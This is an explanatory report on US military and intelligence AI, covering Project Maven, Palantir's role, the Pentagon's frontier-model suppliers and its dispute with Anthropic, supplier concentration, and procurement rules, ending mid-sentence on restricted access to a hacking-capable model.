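# Secret military and intelligence AI in few hands: accountability at home and precedent abroad

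## What is national security AI, and why does it matter who controls it?

National security AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces, intelligence agencies and other bodies use in classified or defence work. The term covers everything from software that drafts memos to software that helps choose what to bomb. A few companies make the most capable systems, and governments keep most uses secret. The best-documented case is the United States, where the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) has been buying commercial AI in growing amounts since 2017.

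### What armed forces and intelligence agencies do with it

Modern militaries record far more than their analysts can watch. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its pictures, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The basic use of AI is therefore to sort this material. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, scan drone and satellite footage and mark the vehicles and people in it. The Pentagon's software now also sifts phone locations, social media posts, and radar and infrared readings, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice. The software can also propose what it finds as targets and suggest which weapons to use. Planners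 are starting to use language models to draft courses of action.

A large share of the money goes to drones. The Pentagon expects to spend $8.9 billion between 2025 and 2029 on AI-enabled aircraft that fly beside crewed squadrons. One team in a Pentagon drone-swarm contest plans to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into machine instructions.

Cyber operations are harder to observe. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the National Security Agency, which handles US signals intelligence, was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model that had strong hacking abilities and was not yet publicly available. At the time, the administration was trying to ban Anthropic from government work.

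Office work, though, has by far the most users. GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025, had almost 1.7 million users by the following July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The portal offered Google's Gemini early on, and the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

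### Models and the networks they run on

Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A frontier model learns from web text, books and code, and the same model can summarise a report, write software or discuss an enemy's intentions. A computer-vision system, by contrast, is trained on specialised data to do one job, such as finding trucks in drone video.

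Most makers of frontier models keep the trained parameters (the "weights") to themselves and sell access. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. This matters for control because a maker can change or withdraw a service it hosts but cannot recall a file that a customer already has. The Pentagon buys both kinds of model. The German broadcaster DW describes Reflection, one of the Pentagon's newer suppliers, as a start-up making powerful open-source AI.

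Secret work adds another barrier. The US government has three main levels of classification (confidential, secret and top secret) and carries classified material on networks closed to the public internet. The Pentagon has its own scale for cloud computing, set out in the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA)'s *Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* (2025). Impact Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified material, and Level 6 is for classified material up to secret. Only a provider under contract to a federal department may offer a Level 6 service, and it must run the service on infrastructure wholly separate from what its other customers use. Users reach the service through private connections to SIPRNet, the military's secret network. DISA still expects the product to be a close copy of the commercial one.

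The guide's levels stop at secret and don't include a Level 7. Breaking Defense calls Impact Level 7 a "semi-official" term for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon uses the term in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 War Department press release announcing deals with eight companies to deploy their technology at Levels 6 and 7.

Getting a model onto such a network is slow, and training one there is harder. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Even on unclassified systems, government users don't always get what the public gets. One official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude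 subscription matched four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). That seems to conflict with the War Department's count, four months earlier, of hundreds of thousands of agents on the same platform.

### Project Maven

The longest-running example is Project Maven, which began with a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, who wanted software to go through drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes the first demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage, and the model marked a chosen type of object with a white dot. The demonstration persuaded Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017. By the end of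 the year, Maven's algorithms were running in Somalia, where special operators found them useless and disconnected them. With a contractor's help, the operators later got some value out of the software, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. More than half of the software's detections were still wrong.

Google was an early partner. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested when they learned of the work, and the company decided not to renew its contract. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms went on supporting operations in Afghanistan until the contract ran out in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had been building something different since 2018: a single screen for viewing the data, the video and the detections.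 Its prototype largely won out over the alternatives. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) gives the more usual account, that Palantir took over Google's contract, but Kraus's is probably better because it rests on Manson's hundreds of interviews.

Palantir started in 2003 and received about $2 million in early funding from In-Q-Tel, the US intelligence agencies' investment arm, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. Palantir's platform became the Maven Smart System, which the company owns and the military licenses.

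In rough outline, the system pulls data into one map. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. A computer-vision model finds a possible target in live video and draws a yellow box around it, and a person checks the label. The software then uses time, distance and fuel to rank the forces that could strike the target. The operator picks one, orders the strike and watches the result without leaving the platform. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same process used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

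CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the targeting cell of the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. The ratio is generous to Maven because it compares an exercise with a war. It also doesn't show how closely the 20 soldiers checked the targets. One officer told Manson that agreeing with the algorithm went "Accept. Accept. Accept."

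Maven made its reputation in the war in Ukraine. From 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to pass Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, as many as 267 in a day. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). NATO bought its own version in 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every combatant command had the system by March 2026, and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg was making it a "program of record", with stable, long-term funding. The war with Iran was already under way by then, and Pentagon officials credit Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, including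 more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Outsiders can't tell from these figures how many of the targets the software proposed, or how often it was wrong.

Language models are a recent addition to national security AI. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude, Anthropic's model, onto classified networks, and Anthropic became the first frontier company to work there. A language model lets an analyst question the system in ordinary English, ask for courses of action, and look for patterns across thousands of detections, more than anyone has time to read. An anonymous official at the agency that handles US satellite imagery told Manson that this made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. No published measurement supports the official's estimate.

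The partnership broke down in 2026. Anthropic wanted to keep contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses." When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. Anthropic is challenging that finding in court. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. In October, Toh and Mullins still doubted that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Several of the reports of difficulty they cite are from March, so Michael's account is more current, though he had good reason to call the switch a success.

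### Three kinds of concentration

People who say that "too few hands" control this technology may mean that few companies can supply it (supplier concentration), that few governments can build or run it (state concentration), or that few people inside a government have access to it and authority over it (internal concentration). Maven's recent history shows why it is a mistake to confuse these meanings.

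The Pentagon has added AI suppliers while reducing the number of agencies that oversee its Maven Smart System. Michael admitted that before the dispute the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and by May 2026 it had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Two agencies had shared oversight of Maven since 2022, but that same spring Feinberg ordered that it move entirely to Stanley's office.

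Among states, access to national security AI can spread rather than concentrate. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026. The contract gives one more government the capability, but it also strengthens Palantir's hold on the market.

Internal access to Maven has spread fast. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and that the Marine Corps widened its own licences on 1 October. Over roughly the same period, the range of software those people worked with shrank. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Access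 does not give users authority over the system, however. A Maven account lets a lieutenant see the map, but not read the contract, examine the error rates or change the rules for using the system.

### The concern in four claims

Who holds that authority matters because the mistakes are lethal and hard for outsiders to see. Toh and Ayoub warn that AI errors can mark civilians as targets even when a person has to approve each target, since operators may come to defer to the machine. A Maven team member drew the opposite lesson from a 2021 US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, arguing that they would have lived had resistance at Google not delayed the technology. Outsiders would need the records to settle which view is right, but Maven's budget is classified and the project has for years been exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information requests.

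The worry about control can be set out as a chain of four claims:

1. Control is narrow. A few companies, states and officials hold the most capable national security AI.
2. Secrecy hides it. People outside that circle cannot learn what the systems do, how well they work or what rules apply.
3. Accountability falls. Accountability is the duty of those who use power to explain it to a body that can find out the facts and impose consequences, and a body without the facts can do neither.
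4. Other states follow. They treat the leading state's practice as a precedent, meaning something to copy, to cite as justification or to offer as evidence of what is lawful.

Each claim could be false even if the others are true. Control might be more widely spread than it looks if open-weight models come close enough to the frontier for military purposes. Secrecy might be less complete than it looks, since Manson got her interviews and the Pentagon has shown Maven at work in public demonstrations. Even if everything were kept secret from the public, accountability could survive if legislators, judges or inspectors with clearances could examine the systems and act on what they found. Accountability can also fail without secrecy, when nobody with power chooses to use it or when inspectors have access but cannot understand the model. The difficulty of understanding the model is half of what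 the legal scholar Ashley Deeks means by a "double black box".

The last claim is the most independent of the four. The first three could all be true of the United States without influencing other countries, because other governments could have had their own reasons for secrecy and for relying on a few suppliers, and would have done both anyway. Poland's contract, for example, would support the claim if Warsaw took on American habits of secrecy and oversight along with the software, but not if it only wanted a good targeting system with a war next door.

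## How many companies and states hold these capabilities?

An analyst who asks Maven a question in plain English depends on at least four kinds of company. One designed the chips that run the model, another operates the data centre, a third trained the model, and Palantir built the software that connects the model to the military's maps and sensor feeds. One layer can have many companies and the next only one, so a single total for "AI suppliers" means little. Since 2025, the number of companies has also risen at some layers and fallen at others.

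### Chips and cloud computing

CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, finds "meaningful concentration" in infrastructure (chips, data centres and cloud services) and in models. It adds that two industry practices may be making this worse: vertical integration, where one company owns several of these layers, and circular financing, where companies invest in their own customers or suppliers.

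Chips are probably the layer with the fewest suppliers. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, for both Nvidia and its rivals. Nvidia is also the only company on the Pentagon's May 2026 list of classified-network suppliers whose main business is chips. Nvidia backs another company on that list, the start-up Reflection, according to Breaking Defense, so the two are not fully independent.

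Slightly more companies supply cloud computing. In 2020 the US intelligence agencies picked Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle for a 15-year programme called the Commercial Cloud Enterprise. Two years later the Pentagon chose all of them except IBM for its own contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, worth up to $9 billion. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon had awarded $1 billion of work under that contract by early 2026, and that the intelligence contracts are reportedly worth tens of billions. Neither total shows how much each provider received, so the work could be evenly divided or nearly all with one company.

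### Model suppliers since July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four developers of frontier models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies were to develop AI workflows for "key national security missions" (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million. Details of the companies' subsequent military work have been hard to get. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, draws on records that his publication, The Intercept, had to sue to obtain.

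Seven months after the four contracts, Claude was still the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). A senior official told Axios that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". By March, the Pentagon had also certified xAI's model, Grok, for classified use, according to Toh and Ayoub.

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later. The announcement did not specify when the models would become available or how much, if anything, the companies would be paid. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still finalising their contracts. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* could not establish whether all eight had full authorisation to operate on those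 networks. Eight companies had therefore agreed to take part, but probably fewer had products running on the networks that day.

The eight also do different things, and four of them were already the Pentagon's cloud contractors.

| Company | Frontier AI contract, July 2025 | Pentagon cloud contract, 2022 | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Frontier models (Gemini) and cloud |
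| OpenAI | Yes | No | Frontier models (ChatGPT) |
| SpaceX | Yes, through xAI | No | Frontier models (Grok) |
| Reflection | No | No | Open-weight models |
| Nvidia | No | No | Chips, and some open-weight models |
| Amazon Web Services | No | Yes | Cloud |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Cloud |
| Oracle | No | Yes | Cloud |
| *Anthropic (not among the eight)* | Yes | No | Frontier models (Claude) |

Of the companies on the list, only Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, train frontier models. Amazon and Microsoft also train models, but the Pentagon's Emil Michael called both "infrastructure companies" when he explained the list. Reflection is harder to classify. It trains its own open-weight models, but the best models of that kind are Chinese and even those trail the frontier, so Reflection doesn't qualify under the usual meaning of "frontier".

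All three frontier developers in the May agreements already had contracts in July 2025. The Pentagon's headline number of companies rose from four to eight, but its choice of frontier developers fell from four to three because it had excluded Anthropic. The May agreements mostly added cloud companies, a chip company and a supplier of open-weight models. These are useful, and Michael wanted "multiple different paths". But if a frontier model fails or falls behind, another cloud provider can't replace it.

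A working product can also arrive long after it is announced. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was coming to the Pentagon's unclassified portal. Users waited more than six months for it, and longer for Grok, which officials had been promising since December. According to Vincent, officials had also said Claude would be added, but the portal ended up with three suppliers instead of the planned four.

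Michael said in September 2026 that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of that month. With ChatGPT and Grok now in Maven, the Pentagon has at least two frontier models in classified use, up from one. The pool could also grow back to four, because a federal judge ruled in late August that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were illegal, though a second case was still before an appeals court.

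### The companies that put it together

Integrators turn models and sensor feeds into tools that commanders can use. Palantir does this with Maven, and Anduril, which Palmer Luckey and others founded in 2017, does it with Lattice. Lattice links drones, surveillance towers and other sensors, and helps operators pick out targets. Toh and Ayoub used defence procurement data to track both companies' revenue.

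For the first, they took the 100 contractors with the highest defence revenue in fiscal year 2025 and calculated each one's median annual growth since 2016. Anduril ranked first at 143% and Palantir fifth at 54%.

The second comparison began in the first year that each company earned more than $10 million from defence, and matched the company with the 20 contractors closest to it in revenue that year. Palantir's defence revenue grew from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, an average of about 34% a year. Anduril's grew from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025, or about 80% a year. Both grew far faster than the contractors they were matched with.

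This is good evidence that two newcomers, Palantir and Anduril, have grown very fast, but much weaker evidence that they dominate anything. Lockheed Martin, the largest contractor, took in $76 billion in 2025, and RTX, the second largest, took in $35 billion. Palantir and Anduril together took in about one-fortieth as much as Lockheed. Fast growth also isn't limited to AI companies, since at least four of the ten fastest growers are construction companies, including Tutor Perini and Kiewit. The first comparison selects companies by their 2025 revenue, so it leaves out any that shrank and fell off the list, though the second comparison doesn't have this problem.

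The bigger difficulty is that nobody has a good total for military AI spending. Lockheed's revenue comes largely from aircraft and missiles, some of which contain AI, but no published figure separates the AI from the rest. A companion explainer from the Brennan Center says that much of the Pentagon's AI-related procurement money has gone to Palantir and Anduril. That may well be right, but the two companies' revenue can't establish it without a total to compare it with.

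Classified spending is missing as well. Toh and Ayoub warn that the parts of the Pentagon with intelligence missions may keep some or all of their AI spending secret, and the military's inventories of its AI systems are secret too. The hidden contracts might belong to Palantir, given its roots in intelligence work, but they might equally belong to the older contractors. Revenue also doesn't show whose technology the military is using. Anthropic, for instance, reached military users through Palantir's and Amazon's systems.

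Dawson, Denford and Desouza, in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, used data from Leadership Connect to count 1,743 federal AI contracts. The Department of Defense held 1,319 of them, which made up 98.9% of the total potential value. Palantir, the non-profit MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC dominated the total value, but none of the five trains frontier models. 87% of the vendors held only one or two contracts. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, which presents the same research, interprets the large number of small vendors as a sign that the government is still experimenting.

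"Potential value", however, is the most the government could spend if it used every contract in full. Dawson and colleagues put the potential value of federal AI contracts at $91.8 billion, but the amount obligated, meaning legally committed, at $7.2 billion, less than 8% of that. The Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir, for example, folded 75 contracts into one with a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years. Toh and Ayoub's table of contracts records $71 million obligated so far, less than 1% of the ceiling. A supplier's rank can therefore depend on whether contracts are counted by their ceilings or by the amounts obligated.

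Some of the small vendors also depend on the big ones. Saildrone, which makes uncrewed boats, and Shield AI, which makes software that flies drones, rely on Palantir for key components. A contract with either company adds a name to the list of suppliers but also benefits Palantir.

### The effective number of suppliers

A list of eight names could describe eight equal competitors, or one company that does nearly everything and seven that do very little. Economists tell these cases apart by calculating an effective number of suppliers. Write each supplier's share of the work as a fraction, square the fractions, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the total:

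N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The sum on the bottom is the chance that two pieces of work picked at random went to the same supplier. With eight equal suppliers, each share is 1/8 and each square is 1/64. The eight squares add up to 1/8, so N is 8, the same as the number of suppliers.

Now suppose the shares are 60, 20, 10, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 per cent. These shares are invented, because the Pentagon does not publish how much it uses each company's products. The squares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01, 0.0016, 0.0004, 0.0004, 0.0001 and 0.0001, which add up to 0.4126. Dividing 1 by that gives about 2.4, so the buyer has eight suppliers but roughly the diversity of two or three equal ones. The largest supplier contributes 0.36 of the 0.4126, so signing up a ninth or tenth small company would hardly change the result.

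The four contracts of July 2025 had equal ceilings, so the effective number was 4 when measured by contract ceiling. It was 1 when measured by use on classified networks, while Claude was the only model there. With two models in Maven, it is between 1 and 2. It would be 2 if ChatGPT and Grok split the work evenly, and about 1.2 if one of them did 90% of it.

Public spending data show how concentrated one small part of the market is. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) covers "commercial solutions openings", a simplified procedure meant to bring new companies into government work. Palantir, which was founded in 2003, won $27 million through it in fiscal 2025. That was 40% of the unclassified total, and no competitor won more. The effective number of companies is therefore between about 2.8, if two others won 40% and 20%, and about 6.25,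 if a great many tiny companies shared the remaining 60%. However, the total was less than $70 million, and a single award of $19.6 million made up most of Palantir's share.

The answer depends heavily on how the shares are measured. If they were based on users, GenAI.mil would far outweigh everything else, and Google would look dominant because Gemini was the only model on the portal for almost nine months. Maven would matter far more than GenAI.mil, which people use for tasks such as filling in travel forms, if the shares were based on strikes. The formula also treats suppliers as independent. If eight models had equal shares but all reached their users through Palantir's software, the effective number would be 8 for models and 1 for integrators.

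### Which states can build, run or buy it

The May list has eight companies, but all of them are American. A count of states should separate those that can build a frontier model from those that can run one or buy a finished system.

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and the United States has a large lead in infrastructure. Brookings cites an estimate that the country had 4,011 data centres in March 2026, nearly eight times as many as any other. This count is only a rough guide to who can train a frontier model, because it ignores the size of each data centre and most do no training. The American lead in the chips used for training could be wider or narrower than eight to one. CNAS recommends that Washington keep a "preponderance of advanced compute" at home and use export controls to limit China's ability to develop frontier AI. That recommendation makes sense only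 if the United States is ahead now and China is the country most likely to catch up.

The strongest public AI models are American. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail them by some months. Companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, also train large models, but only the United States and China have companies at or near the frontier. China's armed forces have their own suppliers, and neither country depends on the other's models for military work.

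A lag of some months may matter a great deal in cyber operations, where the first side to find a flaw in widely used software can exploit it or fix it before the other side knows. It probably matters much less for sorting drone footage or drafting logistics plans, where good data and trained users matter more than having the newest model.

Comparisons of public models can also understate the lead of whichever government has early access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws. It did not release the model to the public, but the National Security Agency reportedly had access. Until a rival matched Mythos, only one company in one country could supply that capability. Such leads may not last long. Michael thinks the leading company changes "every month", or maybe every week.

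Far more states can run a capable model than can build one. Any government with enough suitable chips can put an open-weight model on its own secret networks. CNAS notes that anyone with enough technical skill can remove the safety restrictions from such a model. How far this spreads military capability depends on whether second-best models are good enough. For the commercial market, CNAS considers it an open question whether cheap, "good enough" models will capture a substantial share.

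A state with an AI model is still far from having a system like Maven, which also needs live data, software to combine that data, and people who know how to use both. Buying Maven, as NATO and Poland did, doesn't give a government the means to replace it if Palantir stops supporting it.

### Where the number is shrinking

The number of frontier developers on the Pentagon's approved list has shrunk from four to three. That drop came from a single dispute and the courts could still reverse it, so it is a poor basis for predicting a trend. The number of frontier models in actual use has grown, from one to at least two in classified settings and from one to three on GenAI.mil. The number of states that can use these systems is also growing, through open weights and export sales. There is no sign that the number of states able to build frontier systems has fallen below two, although two is already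 very few.

At the other layers, it is unknown whether control is becoming more or less concentrated. The same four cloud companies have held the Pentagon's contract since 2022, but their shares of the work could have changed a lot. Chip supply was highly concentrated before the May agreements, and adding Nvidia to a list of suppliers did not widen the choice of chip makers. There are many integrators, but Palantir's position is getting stronger: its revenue is up, the Army has combined its Palantir contracts into one, and Maven is replacing older systems. That suggests integration is becoming more concentrated, but nobody outside government can tell by how much without seeing the classified contracts.

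## Why do so few suppliers end up with the work?

Palantir's growing hold on integration has different causes from the shortage of frontier developers or chip makers. High training costs limit who can build a model. Secrecy rules favour companies that already do classified work, and a military that has put its data and users on one platform finds it hard to leave. Governments and AI companies also deliberately restrict some capabilities.

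### The cost of training

A developer pays for a frontier model before earning anything from it. Training takes many thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of data and highly paid researchers, and a failed run can cost as much as a successful one. Serving another customer costs little by comparison, so a developer with many customers can spread the cost of training across them and charge less than a smaller rival.

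*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that the industry's "bigger-is-better" approach favours large technology companies, which control computing infrastructure, training data and the channels through which AI products reach customers. A new developer may have to rent computers from a competitor. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all started after 2014 and reached the frontier, so the barrier seems to be the need to raise billions of dollars rather than newness itself.

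The Pentagon has little influence over the market for AI models. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis by a US military lawyer, notes that commercial companies fund most AI development and aim it at civilian uses, whereas federal money paid for many earlier military technologies. The $200 million ceilings on the July 2025 contracts are small next to what frontier developers spend.

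### Clearances and secure facilities

A company that wants classified work needs cleared staff, a site approved for secret material and a product that runs on a network with no internet connection. Much of the cost is the same however much the company sells. If this fixed cost were $20 million (an invented figure), a company with $1 billion in classified revenue would spend 2% of that revenue on it, while a company with $40 million would spend half.

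A company also needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it before it can apply for a facility clearance. Similarly, under the Pentagon's cloud rules, a provider must have a federal contract before it can offer a secret-level service.

AI developers without an approved system of their own usually use another company's. Anthropic reached classified networks through Palantir and Amazon, and it still relies on Amazon for some unclassified government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that approved security teams could use its Mythos 5.2 model in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government customers. This approach gets a new model supplier into government work quickly, but it can also bring more business to the existing platform.

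Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, so lack of interest is probably not the main obstacle. He ranks the Pentagon's contract law and buying procedures among the biggest barriers. However, companies that answer a survey about defence work may be keener on it than most, and he finished before the boom in military language models.

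### Lock-in through data and integration

Lock-in occurs when changing suppliers costs so much that the buyer stays with the existing one. Besides buying new software, the buyer has to reconnect the data feeds, rebuild the tools that units have made for themselves and retrain the users, all without interrupting operations. The existing supplier can therefore charge more than its rivals and still keep the customer, as long as the difference in price is no more than roughly the cost of switching.

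Toh and Mullins explain that taxpayers funded the development of the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it. Because the government only licenses the software, it cannot hire another company to maintain it and has to keep Palantir or start again. Cloud services can have the same effect. Toh and Mullins give the example of a custom cloud that the Navy cannot move off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it.

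The Pentagon awarded Palantir the May 2024 Maven contract without competition, after receiving one bid, and has since raised its ceiling from $480 million to $1.275 billion, according to HigherGov, a site that compiles federal contract data. A later Maven order also went to Palantir without competition, and HigherGov lists the reason as the government's belief that only one company can supply the product. Palantir probably is the only possible supplier, since nobody else owns Maven, but that is because of how the government originally bought the system.

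The pattern extends beyond Maven. In August 2026 Deputy Secretary Feinberg committed up to $243.9 million to Palantir's software through March 2027 and told Pentagon departments to look for further uses until the end of 2028. Some of the software flags delays in munitions production. Federal rules allow no-bid awards for reasons such as urgency or the lack of another responsible supplier. Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026) reports that Feinberg's memo cited none of these reasons. The Pentagon said it had issued similar memos about other companies.

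Defense One also reports that agencies have committed $3.2 billion to Palantir since 2024, about half of it without competition. Across the government, the share of awards made without competition rose from 12.6% in the first half of 2025 to 14.8% a year later. Palantir's share is much higher, though the comparison is rough because its figure measures dollars and the government-wide figure may count contracts.

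The Army's agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion, makes further purchases easier. It mostly reorganised Palantir's existing business, merging 15 prime contracts and 60 related ones, but it also removed resellers' fees and added volume discounts, according to the U.S. Army (2025). The U.S. Army's *Smarter Acquisition* estimates that the Army's initial enterprise contracts, including those with other companies, could together save up to $5.3 billion over their life.

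Those savings may be real, but a volume discount also makes the next Palantir product cheaper relative to a competitor's. Other defence agencies can also buy through the agreement. The agreement came four months after the Army cancelled a planned $10 billion software procurement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025). Nextgov's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025) reported that the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, called the deal "one of many" that the service wants. Similar agreements with competitors would reduce Palantir's advantage.

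Start-ups can also become dependent. Saildrone and Shield AI build on Palantir's technology, so replacing it would mean redesigning their own products. Larger companies gain influence over other start-ups by investing in them. Scale AI, which has earned more than $100 million from the Army since 2021 for labelling training data, sold 49% of itself to Meta, and its chief executive left to run Meta's main AI lab, according to Toh and Ayoub.

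The government could avoid some of this by building its own systems, but it has lost much of its ability to do so. Toh and Mullins trace the loss to an outsourcing policy that began by the late 1970s and sped up over the next two decades. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies intelligence on foreign militaries, has tried to keep more control with a data system called MARS. Palantir, in this case the outsider asking for a competition, has filed a protest. It argues that the agency is wasting money and breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial product, according to Axios' *Palantir fights Pentagon over key intelligence contract* (2026). The agency replies that it assembled MARS mostly from commercial software in a modular design. MARS has been in development for eight years, so building in-house can be slow.

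Language models seem easier to replace than the platform around them. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Anthropic's models within months. Nobody has tried to replace Maven since it became the military's common platform.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a design that would let officials swap one model for another without rebuilding the rest of the system. Every model would return its output in a common format, and the state would own the software that assigns tasks, applies limits and keeps logs. The paper is conceptual and offers no evidence of how well this would work. The state-owned software would also do much of what Maven does now, so a military that wanted to depend less on model makers might first have to replace Palantir's software.

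### Weaker purchasing rules

A buyer with only one possible supplier can't compare prices. Congress addressed this with the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, after repeated revelations that contractors, mostly in defence, were overcharging. The law applies to contracts above a set value that lack adequate price competition. The contractor must disclose its cost and pricing data, such as labour costs and invoices for similar sales, and certify them as "accurate, complete and current". If the data prove wrong, the government can claim a price adjustment.

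The threshold rose from $100,000 in 1962 to $10 million in 2025. US consumer price inflation alone would have raised it to roughly $1.1 million. A high threshold also makes it easier to split a purchase into contracts that fall below it. Toh and Ayoub cite TransDigm, a parts supplier that avoided giving certified data on 95% of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and made $20.8 million in excess profit.

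Exemptions have weakened the law further. Companies that don't usually sell to the military no longer have to provide certified data, and neither do sellers of "commercial items". In the 1990s Congress widened the definition of commercial items to include military products "of a type" that the public or businesses use. Honeywell doubled the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine after the engine gained commercial status. The Pentagon has also applied the commercial exemption to Maven licences, although commercial customers don't need software that handles classified information, so the prices they pay are a poor guide.

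Critics of the law say that its paperwork causes delays and deters newcomers, especially when a software company has to work out the cost of development or staff training. The Pentagon wants to apply the law less often and rely on competition to control prices. Bowne gives some support for this, since the AI firms he studied preferred flexible contracts that the government awards quickly. Toh and Ayoub reply that the law asks only for costs that a company already tracks, and that contractors can claim back what they spend on complying.

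The critics have a good case when a start-up is seeking its first contract, but a much weaker one for Maven, where there was only one bid and so no competition to hold down the price. Congress could exempt new entrants and still require certified data from any supplier, new or old, that wins a large contract without competition.

The Pentagon also increasingly uses "other transaction" agreements, which Congress created in 1989 to attract unconventional partners such as universities. Spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, and the four frontier AI contracts of July 2025 were agreements of this type. They are exempt from certified pricing requirements and from the laws that promote competition. They also let contractors keep more of the intellectual property that the government pays for, which can make it harder for the government to switch suppliers.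 Most of the money has gone to big traditional contractors, according to Toh and Ayoub.

Looser rules probably help more companies win a first contract, but they favour concentration later, when one supplier is established and the government has less information to challenge its price.

### Restricted access to dangerous models

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. When this programme, Project Glasswing, launched, Anthropic (2026) named 12 participants, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) put the number of organisations with access at about 40, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) later put it at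 roughly 50.

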